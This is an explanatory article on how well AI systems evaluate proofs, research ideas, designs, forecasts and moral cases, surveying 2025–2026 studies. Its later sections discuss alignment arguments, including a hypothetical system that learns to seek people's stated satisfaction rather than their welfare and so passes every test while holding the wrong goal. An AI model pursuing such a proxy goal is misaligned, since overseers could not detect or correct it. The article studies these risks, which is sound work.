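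The proposer can raise many false alarms because the validator is there to dismiss them. Nie and colleagues tested whether the validator has the easier task. When a model judged whether research-level proofs were valid, it ranked a random valid proof above a random invalid one 68% of the time. When the same model judged specific proposed errors, the figure was 90%.

They then compared OSVerify with a single judgment of the whole proof and with a vote of 16 such judgments. Valid proofs of hard theorems are rare, so they let each method wrongly reject at most 5% of them. The table gives the share of invalid proofs that each method rejected within that limit.

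| Proofs | Model | Single judgment | Vote of 16 | OSVerify | OSVerify with trained validator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Putnam competition | gpt-oss-120b | 0% | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Putnam competition | GPT-5 mini | 0% | 58.1% | 82.9% | – |
| *Hard2Verify* | gpt-oss-120b | 54.4% | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| *Hard2Verify* | GPT-5 mini | 66.3% | 82.9% | 85.7% | – |
| First Proof (research) | gpt-oss-120b | 0% | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |
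| First Proof (research) | GPT-5 mini | 0% | 42.6% | 60.0% | – |

The zeros mean that a single judgment wrongly rejected more than 5% of valid proofs, so the only way to stay within the 5% limit was to accept every proof. Voting helps because it shows how confident the model is, but the benefit levels off as more votes are added.

Nie and colleagues used weak models to imitate research that is beyond a model's own ability, since the best models might have solved the problems. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how many bad proofs a current top model would catch. The comparison between methods is more useful, but it has limits. The valid Putnam proofs were official solutions and the invalid ones came from AI models, so a method could score well partly by telling the two styles apart. Training on other Putnam proofs helped far more on the Putnam set than on the other two. The researchers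 also set each threshold using the valid proofs in the test itself, whereas someone judging a new kind of proof would have to set it using older proofs and hope it still fits.

About 40% of the invalid research-level proofs still got through. How much that matters depends on how many of the proofs are valid to begin with. If p is the share of valid proofs, r the share of invalid proofs that a method rejects, and f the share of valid proofs that it wrongly rejects, an expert has to read on average

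1 + (1 − p)(1 − r) / (p(1 − f))

of the accepted proofs for each valid one. OpenAI's release reported results for roughly one in ten of the problems it attempted. With p = 10%, an expert would read ten proofs per valid one with no filter, about seven after a vote, and five after OSVerify with gpt-oss-120b. But in a Google DeepMind study that Liu mentions, an AI agent called Aletheia attempted 700 open Erdős problems and solved four by itself. If every attempt had produced a proof and only those four were valid, the expert would read 175 with no filter and still about 78 after OSVerify.

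With stronger models, the tool has found mistakes that other reviewers missed. Nie and colleagues ran it on eleven of OpenAI's preprints, each claiming to solve a central problem in its field. It found a nontrivial mistake in every one, all of which OpenAI's own model had overlooked. Experts confirmed the mistakes, and the main conclusions survived the corrections.

Another case was a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a question in number theory that had been open for more than fifty years. Human readers and twelve rounds of review by leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI had found nothing wrong, but OSVerify found an error. According to Liu, OSVerify was running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model than some of those that had missed the error, so its method probably explains why it succeeded.

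Both accounts come from the tool's developers, since Liu also helped build OSVerify, and both describe successes. A tool that flagged every paper would catch all eleven flawed papers, but its users would waste time on false alarms. The benchmark results are better evidence that OSVerify can avoid flagging valid proofs, though those tests used other models and mostly shorter proofs.

### Checking every step

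A stricter approach is to accept a proof only after confirming each step. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026), an AI agent had to rewrite each step in more detail and list what it took from earlier in the proof, what it took from other published work, and what was routine. If a step used an outside theorem, the agent had to state the theorem exactly, give a proof or source, and confirm that its conditions held. If the agent got stuck justifying a step, it rejected the proof.

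Sun tested the method in June 2026 on 21 AI-written proofs from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians gave AI systems problems from their own unpublished research. Experts had found 11 of the proofs valid and 10 invalid. A rejection counted as correct only if the method also identified a faulty step. These are averages over three runs:

| Method | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) | Invalid proofs rejected (of 10) |
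| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 reads the whole proof | 8.3 | 7.7 |
| Codex 5.4 reads the whole proof strictly | 7.3 | 8 |
| Codex 5.4 reads one sentence at a time | 9 | 9 |
| Sun's agent | 8 | 10 |

Sun's agent classified no more proofs correctly overall than the much simpler method of reading one sentence at a time. It accepted no invalid proofs, but it was tested on only ten. A method that missed a quarter of invalid proofs would still catch ten in a row about 6% of the time. Sun also found that Gemini 3.1 Pro classified all 21 proofs correctly when asked to find any flaws or serious gaps. The prompt may have been a good one, or, as Sun suspects, the model may have trained on online discussions of these proofs.

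The agent's three false rejections show that a strict reader can lack knowledge of what a field leaves unstated. One proof divided by numbers that its stated conditions allowed to be zero. The author hadn't said that these numbers were positive because specialists assume it. Another proof used a property that researchers in its field assume for a certain kind of group, although the general definition does not guarantee it. The agent accepted this second proof when Sun gave it a reference solution. Mathematicians agree on what makes a proof correct, but what a proof may leave out varies from field to field, and a new field has no settled conventions to learn.

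Barkallah and colleagues also break proofs up, but into larger blocks, each with its premises, conclusion and argument written out. One olympiad proof established that a set could not contain both a number d and its negative −d, but later treated this as proof that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. That is a much stronger claim, since the set could still contain 1 and −2. The two claims are easy to confuse in a long text, but the checker caught the mistake once it had the earlier conclusion and the later argument side by side.

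Referees had identified 24 errors in 16 First Proof submissions. A single pass of the block-by-block method found 66% of them, compared with 54% for a single pass over the ordinary text. With either method, about three quarters of the objections were correct. A smaller model, run eight times on each proof, found around 90% of the errors in olympiad proofs but only roughly 60% of the known errors in 100 research papers. The papers were longer and more specialised, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop comes from unfamiliar material.

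Some errors are hard to find because nothing in the wording signals them. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, studied eight failed First Proof answers by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much weaker model than today's best. Every answer relied on at least one important unjustified claim. One introduced a false claim as "a fundamental result in constructive field theory" and then reasoned correctly from it. A search for phrases like that, with a second model judging the hits, exposed the problem in only four of the eight. The other four had no such giveaway, and some applied a real theorem where its conditions did not hold. New methods are probably prone to this last error, since they often apply old theorems in new settings.

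Human referees are an imperfect standard for all of these tests. In the second round of First Proof, two or three experts refereed each of 39 submissions. Barkallah and colleagues left out one weak system, then kept only the proofs that all the referees called essentially flawless or that all of them thought needed major revision, which left 16. On the rest, the referees had disagreed or agreed on a verdict in between. Published proofs also contain mistakes. Quanta Magazine reports that the startup Axiom Math found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers while formalising the classification of finite simple groups, a proof that runs to tens of thousands of pages.

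### What a system's own approval is worth

With a formal proof, it doesn't matter that the system is judging its own work, because anyone can run the code through Comparator and get the same verdict, however untrustworthy the author. The system's approval is least reliable where it also wrote the formal statement. OpenAI's release shows how large this weakness can be before anyone has read the statements. Reading them takes expertise, but far less time than refereeing the proofs.

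A system's approval of its own proof is much weaker evidence when the system has only reread the proof. In First Proof's first round, in February 2026, an OpenAI model attempted all ten problems, and experts judged about five of its answers correct. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. By October the company's models were much better, but the eleven preprints suggest a different kind of unreliability. The model was right about the main conclusions but wrongly judged the proofs to be free of mistakes. That is good enough for a mathematician who wants to know which conjectures to believe, but others may build on a faulty step, as two of the withdrawn papers did.

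Approval is stronger evidence that a proof is valid when the model searches for specific errors or checks every step, though how much stronger depends on the problem. In the example where one proof in ten is valid, a proof that passes OSVerify with a weak model has about a one in five chance of being valid. A better model should raise that chance, but harder problems lower it because fewer of the proofs are valid. If the same model wrote the proof, it may miss a mistake for the same reason it made it, and repeating the check will not help much.

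A system can use both methods, judging its ideas in ordinary language while it searches and then formalising the ones that survive. Approving a wrong proof then mostly wastes computing time, because the proof will fail when the system tries to formalise it. Discarding a correct proof is a greater loss, because the system never checks it in Lean.

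## Can AI systems judge new ideas, designs and strategies that no program can check?

Lean can't check a research idea, a design or a strategy. An evaluator has to judge a research idea before anyone tries it, a design by whichever properties people have measured, and a strategy by consequences that haven't happened yet. The standards are familiar in each case, but the verdict depends on facts outside the work being judged.

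### Is the idea new?

Systems that generate research ideas often rely on a language model to discard the unoriginal ones. In 2026, several groups tested whether models can recognise originality.

*On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) used language models to help reconstruct 1,434 research questions pursued in 746 recent computer science papers. Six models then read the earlier work that had prompted each question and proposed five questions of their own. Two of these models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, also served as judges.

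When the judges scored one question at a time, both rated GPT-5.5's best question as less obvious than the authors' in 27% of cases. When they saw the questions together, the share rose to 49%. For 50 cases, two human experts also compared these two questions without knowing which was which.

| Judge | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the authors' question | Tie |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
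| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |

The experts agreed with each other in 60% of cases and with the AI judges in only 22% to 40%. The optimizer's curse may explain part of the AI judges' preference, because their favourite of five questions was compared with a single question from the authors.

The experts complained that many of GPT-5.5's questions were narrow and stuck too closely to the earlier papers. Gemini also detected this when the researchers asked about it directly. It rated how closely the questions were tied to their sources on a scale from 0 to 3, with higher scores for closer ties, and gave GPT-5.5's questions 1.35 and the authors' questions 0.47. But this flaw didn't seem to affect Gemini's judgments of whether a question was obvious.

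A judge's verdict can also depend on the wording of the request. Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026), in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models on submissions to ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference. They paired highly rated papers that reviewers had praised as original with poorly rated papers whose originality reviewers had disputed. In a second set of pairs, the less novel idea came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was given only the name of a research area.

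One prompt told the judge that reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not, and asked which was which. Another asked only which idea was novel, without mentioning reviewers. On the pairs with AI ideas, switching to the second prompt lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 52.6 points and changed its verdict on 56% of the pairs. The accuracy figure assumes that the AI ideas were less novel, and a computer science professor who compared 30 of the pairs blind agreed every time. The changed verdicts are a problem even without that assumption, because two different verdicts on the same pair can't both be right.

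On the pairs of human ideas, the same prompt change lowered Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy by about 21 points and GPT-5.4's by only about 7. Someone who tested both models on human papers alone would have judged GPT-5.4 steadier, but its accuracy fell sharply on AI ideas.

Giving the judges related papers to read helped little. One judge had correctly called an idea novel because it combined two concepts, but after reading papers about each concept separately, it dismissed the idea as a combination of existing ones. Many parts of the unit distance proof were also already in the literature.

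Models also avoid extreme ratings. For *Is this Idea Novel?*, Schopf and Färber (2026) built RINoBench, a benchmark of 1,381 ideas from earlier ICLR submissions, with novelty scores from 1 to 5 based on the reviewers' ratings. They tested seven models on 277 of the ideas, and the models mostly answered 3 or 4. None gave a 1 to any idea whose benchmark score was 1. The most accurate models, GPT-5 and o3, missed the benchmark score by 0.93 points on average. Given how the scores in the test set are spread, a program that always answered 3 would have missed by only 0.86.

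The models' written reasons were much better than their scores. GPT-5's explanations covered nearly 90% of the reviewers' points about what was already known and 86% of their points about what was new. Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa (2026) found in *Think-Probe-Respond* that GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 also tended to give middling scores. They then trained a simple classifier to predict the reviewers' scores from the internal states of open models at the end of their reasoning. Its predictions were, on average, 22% better than those of the best alternative method for the same model. Some of the error therefore seems to arise when a model turns its assessment into a score, although even the classifier was often wrong.

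*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) makes a much larger comparison, using 25,139 expert ratings of research ideas. No model's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the experts' on any dimension (1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relationship). The experts rated weak ideas harshly, while the models found almost every idea acceptable and rated AI ideas as more novel than human ones.

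The newest models may be better judges. For *InsightPro* (2026), three experts and several models rated 72 ideas on six dimensions. GPT-6 Astra's ratings correlated with the experts' at 0.59, about the same as the experts' ratings correlated with each other (0.57). But GPT-6 Astra had generated all the ideas, so this test can't show whether it would favour AI ideas over human ones. Correlation also can't show whether a judge rates every idea too highly.

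### Is the idea any good?

Most of these experiments are about novelty, which is different from quality. Training a language model entirely on railway timetables may be a new idea, but it is unlikely to produce a useful model.

*HindSight* (2026) compares an AI judge's ratings of AI-generated ideas with the research that people later did. Ideas that the judge rated as more novel were less likely to match later research (a correlation of −0.29), while ideas that it rated as more feasible were more likely to match (0.25). The judge may have mistaken ideas that sounded original for ideas that anticipated later research. But the measure undervalues truly original ideas, because an idea that nobody else would have had won't match anyone's later work.

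A better test of an idea is to carry it out. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each of them an idea for a new way of prompting language models. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the other 24. Each researcher spent about 100 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. Experts who didn't know where the ideas came from then scored the finished projects from 1 to 10. Si and colleagues compared these scores with those that experts had given the ideas before anyone tried them.

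| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas lost their whole lead. Their scores fell more than the human ideas' scores, and this difference is statistically significant on all four measures. The human ideas ended up ahead, but with only 43 projects, that lead could be due to chance.

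Human experts gave all these scores, so the study is direct evidence only about AI ideas and human judges, but it does show how hard judging new ideas is. Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed that a method would work and asked whether it would be interesting if it did. Afterwards they noticed that comparisons were missing, that methods needed a lot of computing power and, in one case, that the method was hardly better than a basic prompt. Even the novelty scores of the AI ideas fell, although testing an idea doesn't change how novel it is.

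Presentation can also sway experts. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), experts chose between pairs of AI-written research proposals. When the two systems behind the proposals were about equally good, the experts preferred the longer proposal 53% to 59% of the time.

An evaluator can learn from records of what worked. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two competing methods from conference papers had done better in the papers' own tests. Models without special training, including o3, did about as well as guessing. After the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it a tool for finding related papers, it chose correctly on 77% of pairs that included at least one newer method.

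They also compared this system with 25 human experts on 45 difficult pairs. The system got 29 right. A majority vote of five experts per pair got 22, and the best expert on each topic would have got 27. The sample is small, but it gives no sign that experts judge these pairs better than the system. In another test, on unpublished projects that included AI-generated ideas, the system was right 64% of the time.

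GPT-4.1 had presumably already been trained on many research papers, yet it did no better than guessing. To do better, it needed further training on thousands of examples of which method won. This is a problem for the coverage premise, because people write far more about what makes research good than about which untested ideas later succeeded. For an entirely new kind of idea, there may be no such examples.

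### Properties that nobody measured

A design is easier to judge than an idea if someone can build and test it. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked Claude Fable 5.1 to improve a text classifier, and it proposed adding a second model and averaging their predictions. The change reduced the classifier's *log loss*, a standard measure of error, from 0.432 to 0.361. Log loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the classifier assigned to the right answer, so a typical p rose from about 65% to 70%.

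Averaging models is an old method, but the same test would work for a very strange design because it uses only the predictions. The test doesn't measure how much slower the new classifier is or how well it handles text from other sources. Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, recommends that researchers state both what a test supports and the stronger claim that it doesn't support. For example, if a robotic laboratory makes a material that meets its criteria, that doesn't show the material is new or ready for use.

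John Wentworth thinks that people often buy products with serious flaws they never notice. His example from 2022 is a portable air conditioner with one hose. The machine takes in air from the room, cools some of it, and uses the rest to carry the heat out of the window. Warm outdoor air then seeps into the house to replace the air blown out. A machine with two hoses avoids this by using outdoor air to carry the heat away. Wentworth argued that buyers feel the cold air from the machine and give it five stars, without blaming it for the warm air coming in elsewhere.

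Paul Christiano thought that the flaw was modest and that existing tests had already captured it. He pointed to official efficiency ratings and to a comparison by the review site Wirecutter that found little difference between one hose and two. Wentworth distrusted both, for reasons he gives in *Preregistration*, the post announcing his own experiment. The official rating gives 80% of its weight to conditions in which the outdoor air is only 3°F warmer than the indoor air, so the air that seeps in does little harm. Wirecutter had measured temperatures only within six feet of the machine.

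Christiano estimated the share of the cooling that a one-hose machine loses as

(T_outside − T_inside) / (T_exhaust − T_inside).

Air leaving through the hose removes heat in proportion to the fraction's denominator, and the air that replaces it adds heat in proportion to the numerator. He guessed that the exhaust would be about 130°F and expected a second hose to increase the difference between indoor and outdoor temperature by 33% to 43%. Wentworth predicted an increase of at least 50%, and probably about 100%.

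Wentworth then fitted a second hose, made of cardboard, to his own air conditioner. The difference between indoor and outdoor temperatures grew by only 10% with the fan on low and 19% with it on high, so both predictions were wrong. But the room had stayed 13°F cooler than the outdoors even with the machine off, perhaps because the neighbouring rooms were cool. The differences he measured therefore included cooling that the machine didn't do.

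In *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion*, Wentworth instead compares the room's temperature with its temperature when the machine was off. With the fan on high, the machine cooled the room by 2.6°F with one hose and 5.1°F with two. He admits that he chose this analysis after seeing the results. Subtracting the 13.1°F difference from the high-fan results gives 5.6°F and 9.1°F, an improvement of about 60%. The exhaust was only about 99°F with one hose. With the measured temperatures, Christiano's formula predicts an improvement of 75% to 180%.

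Some commenters thought Wentworth had missed the point. With one hose, the machine had cooled the room to about 66°F on a hot day, which is colder than many people want. Shops also sell two-hose machines to anyone who prefers them. So it isn't clear that the buyers made a mistake.

The experiment does show that people can measure a familiar criterion badly. Everyone wanted to know how well the machine cools, but the official rating, the reviewers and Wentworth's first analysis all missed part of the answer. An AI evaluator that had learned from ratings and reviews would probably have missed it too. The risk is greater with a new kind of design, because nobody has yet learned which properties need testing. In Christiano's favour, the warm air was easy to investigate once someone had pointed it out. An AI system might therefore help by suggesting what to measure, even if people don't trust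 its overall verdict.

### Good values and bad forecasts

Nobody can measure the consequences of a strategy before carrying it out, so an evaluator has to predict them. A standard way to write the value of a strategy a is

V(a) = Σ P(o | a) U(o),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, P(o | a) is the probability of an outcome if someone carries out the strategy, and U(o) is how good that outcome would be. The claim that AI systems know human standards well is about U. (Whether they still know them when the outcome itself is unprecedented is a separate question.) A new strategy can make P hard to estimate even if U is exactly right.

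Suppose a city wants to reduce road deaths. Lower speed limits would prevent 10 a year. A new type of junction would prevent 30 a year if drivers adapt to it, but cause 20 extra deaths a year if they don't. If p is the probability that drivers adapt, the junctions would prevent 30p − 20(1 − p) deaths a year on average, which is more than 10 only if p is above 60%. An evaluator that puts p at 80% would expect the junctions to prevent 20 deaths a year and recommend them. If the right figure is 40%, they would prevent none on average, and lower speed limits would be the better choice. The evaluator would have recommended the wrong option because it overestimated p, even though it was right that fewer deaths are better.

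Machine learning experiments are a useful test of forecasting because there is little dispute that a lower error is better. Bansal and colleagues had three models propose 288 changes to programs for eight tasks, asking for improvements half the time and worse results the other half. Five models then predicted the effect of each change from the code. The researchers could use 269 of the proposals.

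Claude Opus 5.5 did best. In 82% of cases, it correctly predicted whether a change would help or hurt, and its forecasts accounted for about half the variation in the actual results (R² = 0.49). Under a simple statistical model, the change it ranks highest would bring about 70% of the gain from the best change available. Its accuracy varied a lot between tasks, with an R² of 0.94 for detecting toxic comments and 0.39 for identifying dog breeds. Raising its reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest increased the overall R² from 0.35 to 0.49. The researchers didn't test human experts on the same changes.

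The models showed no sign of favouring their own proposals, unlike the novelty judges that favoured AI-written questions. Perhaps a proposal's wording sways a model less when the model has to forecast one particular number.

Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate large changes. When a change improved the score by 2 standard deviations, for example, Opus 5.5 typically predicted about 1.2. But a forecaster who can't tell in advance which changes will be large *should* predict something smaller. Someone choosing among proposals starts from the forecasts, and the proposals with the highest forecasts will tend to improve the score by less than predicted. The published figures imply that when Opus 5.5 predicts an improvement of 1 standard deviation, the actual improvement averages about 0.8.

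Knowledge from earlier experiments improves models' forecasts of new ones. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) uses records of more than 2,600 experiments from nine AI research projects. Knowledge from these records helped models rank untried changes within the same project, and sometimes in others. In one test, knowledge from three projects reduced *selection regret* (how far the chosen option falls short of the best one) by 78% in a fourth. This is good evidence that forecasting ability can carry over to new cases, although all the projects were about language models.

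Most strategies have no such records. A government can't try a policy thousands of times, and it never sees what would have happened under the policies it rejected. Models' forecasts outside machine learning also have biases. Bansal and colleagues cite research in which language models gave probabilities too close to 50% on yes-or-no questions and overestimated the effects of social science experiments. An evaluator that overestimated effects would approve too many social programmes even if it valued their results correctly.

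Long strategies also depend on many forecasts. If a plan needs ten forecasts to be right, and each has an independent 82% chance, all ten will be right only about 14% of the time. Planners can avoid much of this risk by revising the plan after each step, provided that mistakes show up early and are reversible. The evaluator can help by stating its forecasts separately from its verdict. The city can't easily check the claim that the new junctions are best, but it can build one and see whether drivers adapt.

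## Does a familiar idea of human welfare settle unfamiliar cases?

Fewer road deaths are plainly better, so the city with the new junctions only had to forecast how they would affect deaths. Other plans lead to situations nobody has lived through, and we could forecast those situations perfectly and still not know whether they would be good for people.

The answer is often obvious even when the case is unfamiliar. Byrnes can oppose a super-plague without any experience of one, because it would kill people. Many new things affect people in familiar ways, even if the way they work is new. For example, a poison made of a new molecule still harms people as other poisons do.

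Language models have had plenty of chances to learn these reasons. A commenter on Byrnes's review, *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, says their training data probably includes millions of personal stories with other people's reactions, judges' decisions, and thousands of philosophy books. A model that has learned roughly the human idea of welfare from this material should be able to judge any new outcome that helps or hurts people in a familiar way. Researchers have tested how well models do this on cases that probably aren't in their training data.

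### Moral judgments in odd cases

Psychologists have collected hundreds of short descriptions of good and bad behaviour, along with people's ratings of them. In 2023 Danica Dillion and others found that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 of these descriptions correlated with people's at 0.95. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, suspected that language models were responding to familiar wording. They changed a few words in each of 30 of the descriptions to give them a different meaning. Then 374 Americans and four models rated the behaviour from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical).

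| Original / reworded behaviour | People | GPT-4o-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Campaigned to release *wrongfully* / *rightfully* convicted prisoners | 2.60 / −1.35 | 3.86 / 3.81 |
| Always pays debts before buying *things for themselves* / *food for their children* | 2.56 / −0.32 | 3.70 / 3.81 |
| Cut off a local elder's beard to *shame* / *shave* him | −2.94 / 0.48 | −3.90 / −3.82 |
| Closed the elevator door before an elderly *neighbour* / *mosquito* could get in | −2.36 / 1.22 | −3.47 / −3.28 |

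Across all 30 descriptions, the rewording moved people's average rating by 2.2 points and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.4. Ratings from Llama 3.1, a larger model, moved by 1.2 points, as did those from a version of it trained on about ten million responses from psychological experiments. Every model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or above on the original wordings, but the highest correlation on the new wordings was 0.64.

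Dillion's group objected that many of the new descriptions make no sense, such as one about a person who "rescued a tree from an injured kitten". For *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (2026), Dillion, Liu and colleagues wrote 72 new scenarios that varied how much someone helped or harmed, how vulnerable the other person was, or what the actor intended. They asked 727 people how clear each scenario was and how moral the behaviour was. The judgments of models, including a version of GPT-5, matched people's more closely when the scenarios were clear.

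The complaint is fair about the kitten. But the case of someone who pays off debts before feeding their children is clear, and GPT-4o-mini still gave that person nearly the highest possible rating. The models Schröder and colleagues tested were old or small by today's standards, so newer ones probably make this mistake less often.

A model also has to identify what matters in a case before it can judge the case. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, had six models and some members of the public answer questions about 12 published moral dilemmas. About 590 other people then compared the answers in pairs. No model did worse than the public on any of five skills, which included identifying the morally relevant details, weighing them and reaching a conclusion. GPT-4o did better than the public on four.

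The researchers repeated the test with 12 unpublished stories, removing morally loaded words and leaving in irrelevant details. Three of the six models did worse than the public at spotting what mattered. The published scores imply that, on this skill, people comparing the answers would prefer the human one to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's about 59% of the time. All six models still did about as well as the public at reaching a conclusion. Professional philosophers did no better than the public at anything, so either the skill is widespread or the people comparing the answers couldn't recognise expertise.

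Kilov and colleagues changed two things at once by using stories that were new to the models and whose moral content was harder to identify. The second change imitates real work well, though, because a plan for a new kind of factory doesn't come with its harms pointed out.

Researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities want to test AI's moral competence with stranger cases. Tech Edition's *Google proposes a new method to test whether AI understands ethics* describes one in which a father donates sperm to help his son have a child. The case resembles incest but has different ethical implications, so a model that condemns it as incest has probably matched the pattern without understanding the reasons against incest. According to UAB, the American university where one of the researchers works, people need evidence of a model's moral competence before they rely on it to decide who gets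 an organ transplant.

Even the sperm donation case is unusual but not unprecedented. Nobody can collect people's opinions of a situation nobody has thought of yet, so experiments with human baselines cannot cover the cases where the argument most needs evidence.

### What corrects a wrong value?

Yudkowsky thinks that a system's beliefs will hold up better in new situations than its values, because the world corrects only the beliefs. An AI system that overestimates the strength of a new alloy will design a bridge that falls down. Training can use the failed prediction to correct the belief and improve how the system forms beliefs. But a system that wants people to *say* they are satisfied, when its developers meant it to want them to be well off, can still design bridges that stand, make accurate predictions and get excellent survey results. Yudkowsky says that reality doesn't "hit back"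 against a goal that fits the tested cases and is wrong elsewhere.

Byrnes argues that this matters most for new things. Experiments can correct a system's beliefs in any field, even when it moves from physics to biotechnology, but he sees no comparable source of truth about what is good or bad.

The usual reply is that people provide the feedback. Developers mark bad outputs, write down principles and collect complaints, and training can use all of these much as it uses failed predictions. Joe Carlsmith, who writes about AI risk in the essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, finds it notable that fairly basic methods like these have produced good behaviour even in situations somewhat unlike those in training.

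The reply works where people can see a result and recognise it as harmful. A badly designed bridge falls down whether or not anyone understands it, whereas a wrong value in a new field goes uncorrected until somebody notices. (Reality can also be slow to correct beliefs, as with forecasts about policies that no government has tried.)

A system trained on human feedback also learns human mistakes. Byrnes gives the example of research on dangerous viruses, which governments fund even though he thinks the risk of a leak far outweighs the benefits. A system trained to do what people approve of will help with that research. Building a system that would talk people out of it requires training on something other than their approval, and nobody has worked out what that should be.

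### Ev and the ice cream

A system could also satisfy its human teachers completely and still have learned the wrong criterion. Byrnes illustrates this with a story about Ev, a demigod who designed human beings 100,000 years ago and wanted them to pass on their genes. She gave them a liking for sweet food, among other drives, and tested the design in Africa, where it led people to eat sensibly. She then left them alone until 2025, when she returned to find that the same liking led them to eat ice cream.

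People have no trouble judging ice cream, even though nobody had tasted any when Ev ran her tests. The food is new, but the liking for sugar is the same as ever and gives a clear answer. Unfortunately, the answer is no longer much of a guide to which foods help people survive and have children. More generally, if two criteria c and c′ give the same verdict on every artifact a in the training data,

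c(a) = c′(a),

then no test on those artifacts can show which of the two an evaluator has learned. Only a new artifact that separates them can, and by then the evaluator may already be in use.

Language models may have learned stand-ins of this kind for moral judgment. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) compared how five models and two groups of people (125 and 742) judged a doctor who either kept quiet about fraudulent billing or reported it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. The models' judgments about which of these choices reflected well on the doctor's character broadly matched people's.

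People and models disagreed about the doctor's motives. The smaller group of people rated the doctor's desire to help others about the same whether the doctor reported the fraud or kept quiet (a change of −0.01 on a six-point scale). Every model rated it higher when the doctor reported the fraud, by between 0.65 and 3.52 points. Reporting also made people more suspicious that the doctor wanted to harm a colleague, and those who suspected this thought worse of the doctor. The link between this suspicion and a worse opinion of the doctor was weaker in four of the five models.

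If a doctor reported fraud purely to ruin a rival, people might condemn the doctor while the models still approved, because the difference in motives hardly affects the verdict in ordinary cases. Wu and Dreher didn't test this, and their results are only correlations. The models' ratings also bunched near the top of the scale, which can make a link look weaker than it is.

Other comparisons also suggest that average agreement can hide large differences. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's ratings of 60 situations correlated highly with those of 940 people but differed clearly from them in 52. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2025) examines the reasons given for judgments of 1,618 real dilemmas from an online advice forum. The ten most common values made up 81.6% of those that models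 mentioned, compared with 35.2% for people. An evaluator that relies on so few values could easily miss an unusual kind of harm.

One reply to the story of Ev is that she had only crude tools. Another commenter on Byrnes's post argues that goals based on concepts carry over to new situations better than goals based on sensations. Someone who wants to be healthy can work out that ice cream is bad for them, even if it tastes good. Carlsmith adds that evolution couldn't have made people want to spread their genes, because until recently nobody had the concept. Language models learn what "honesty" and "harmlessness" mean early in training, so developers can try to build goals out of those concepts.

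This is an advantage, but a model's concept of welfare can itself be a proxy for welfare. In most text, people who are doing well say so and people who are suffering complain, so a model might learn a concept of welfare that is partly about complaints. Such a model would misjudge a drug that left people miserable but unable to object. Byrnes also warns that there is no precedent for fixing a learned concept as a permanent goal and then letting a system change its whole understanding of the world.

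### No vehicles in the park

Ev's goal is also unclear. Byrnes imagines people replacing their DNA with a synthetic molecule that never causes cancer. Ev might be pleased if she wanted people to have descendants, or horrified if she wanted them to pass on DNA. If she never considered this possibility, there may be no fact about which she wanted.

In 1958, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule clearly forbids cars, but it is unclear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart said that general words have a core of settled cases, surrounded by cases where their meaning doesn't settle whether they apply. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he called this "open texture" and explained that the rule's aim is also unsettled in such cases. The people who wrote the rule wanted a peaceful park, but they had never weighed that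 peace against the pleasure of a child in an electric toy car. Whoever decides that case has to weigh the two, and in doing so makes the aim more definite.

The toy car case therefore differs from the ice cream case. Ev's people had a criterion that gave the wrong answer, whereas the park rule gives no answer until someone extends it.

Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, objected that a rule's purpose matters more than Hart allowed. If veterans want to put a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial, the truck is certainly a vehicle, but it is far from obvious that the rule was meant to keep it out. An AI system that understands purposes could handle many such cases, but it would still get stuck where the purposes conflict in a way nobody has considered.

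People's judgments become less settled in odd cases. In Schröder and colleagues' published figures, people disagreed more about the reworded description than the original in 28 of 30 cases, and the standard deviation of their ratings rose from about 1.6 to 2.2 on average. Some of that increase comes from confusion about the descriptions involving mosquitoes and kittens. But the description of freeing rightfully convicted prisoners is clear, and its ratings had the widest spread of all.

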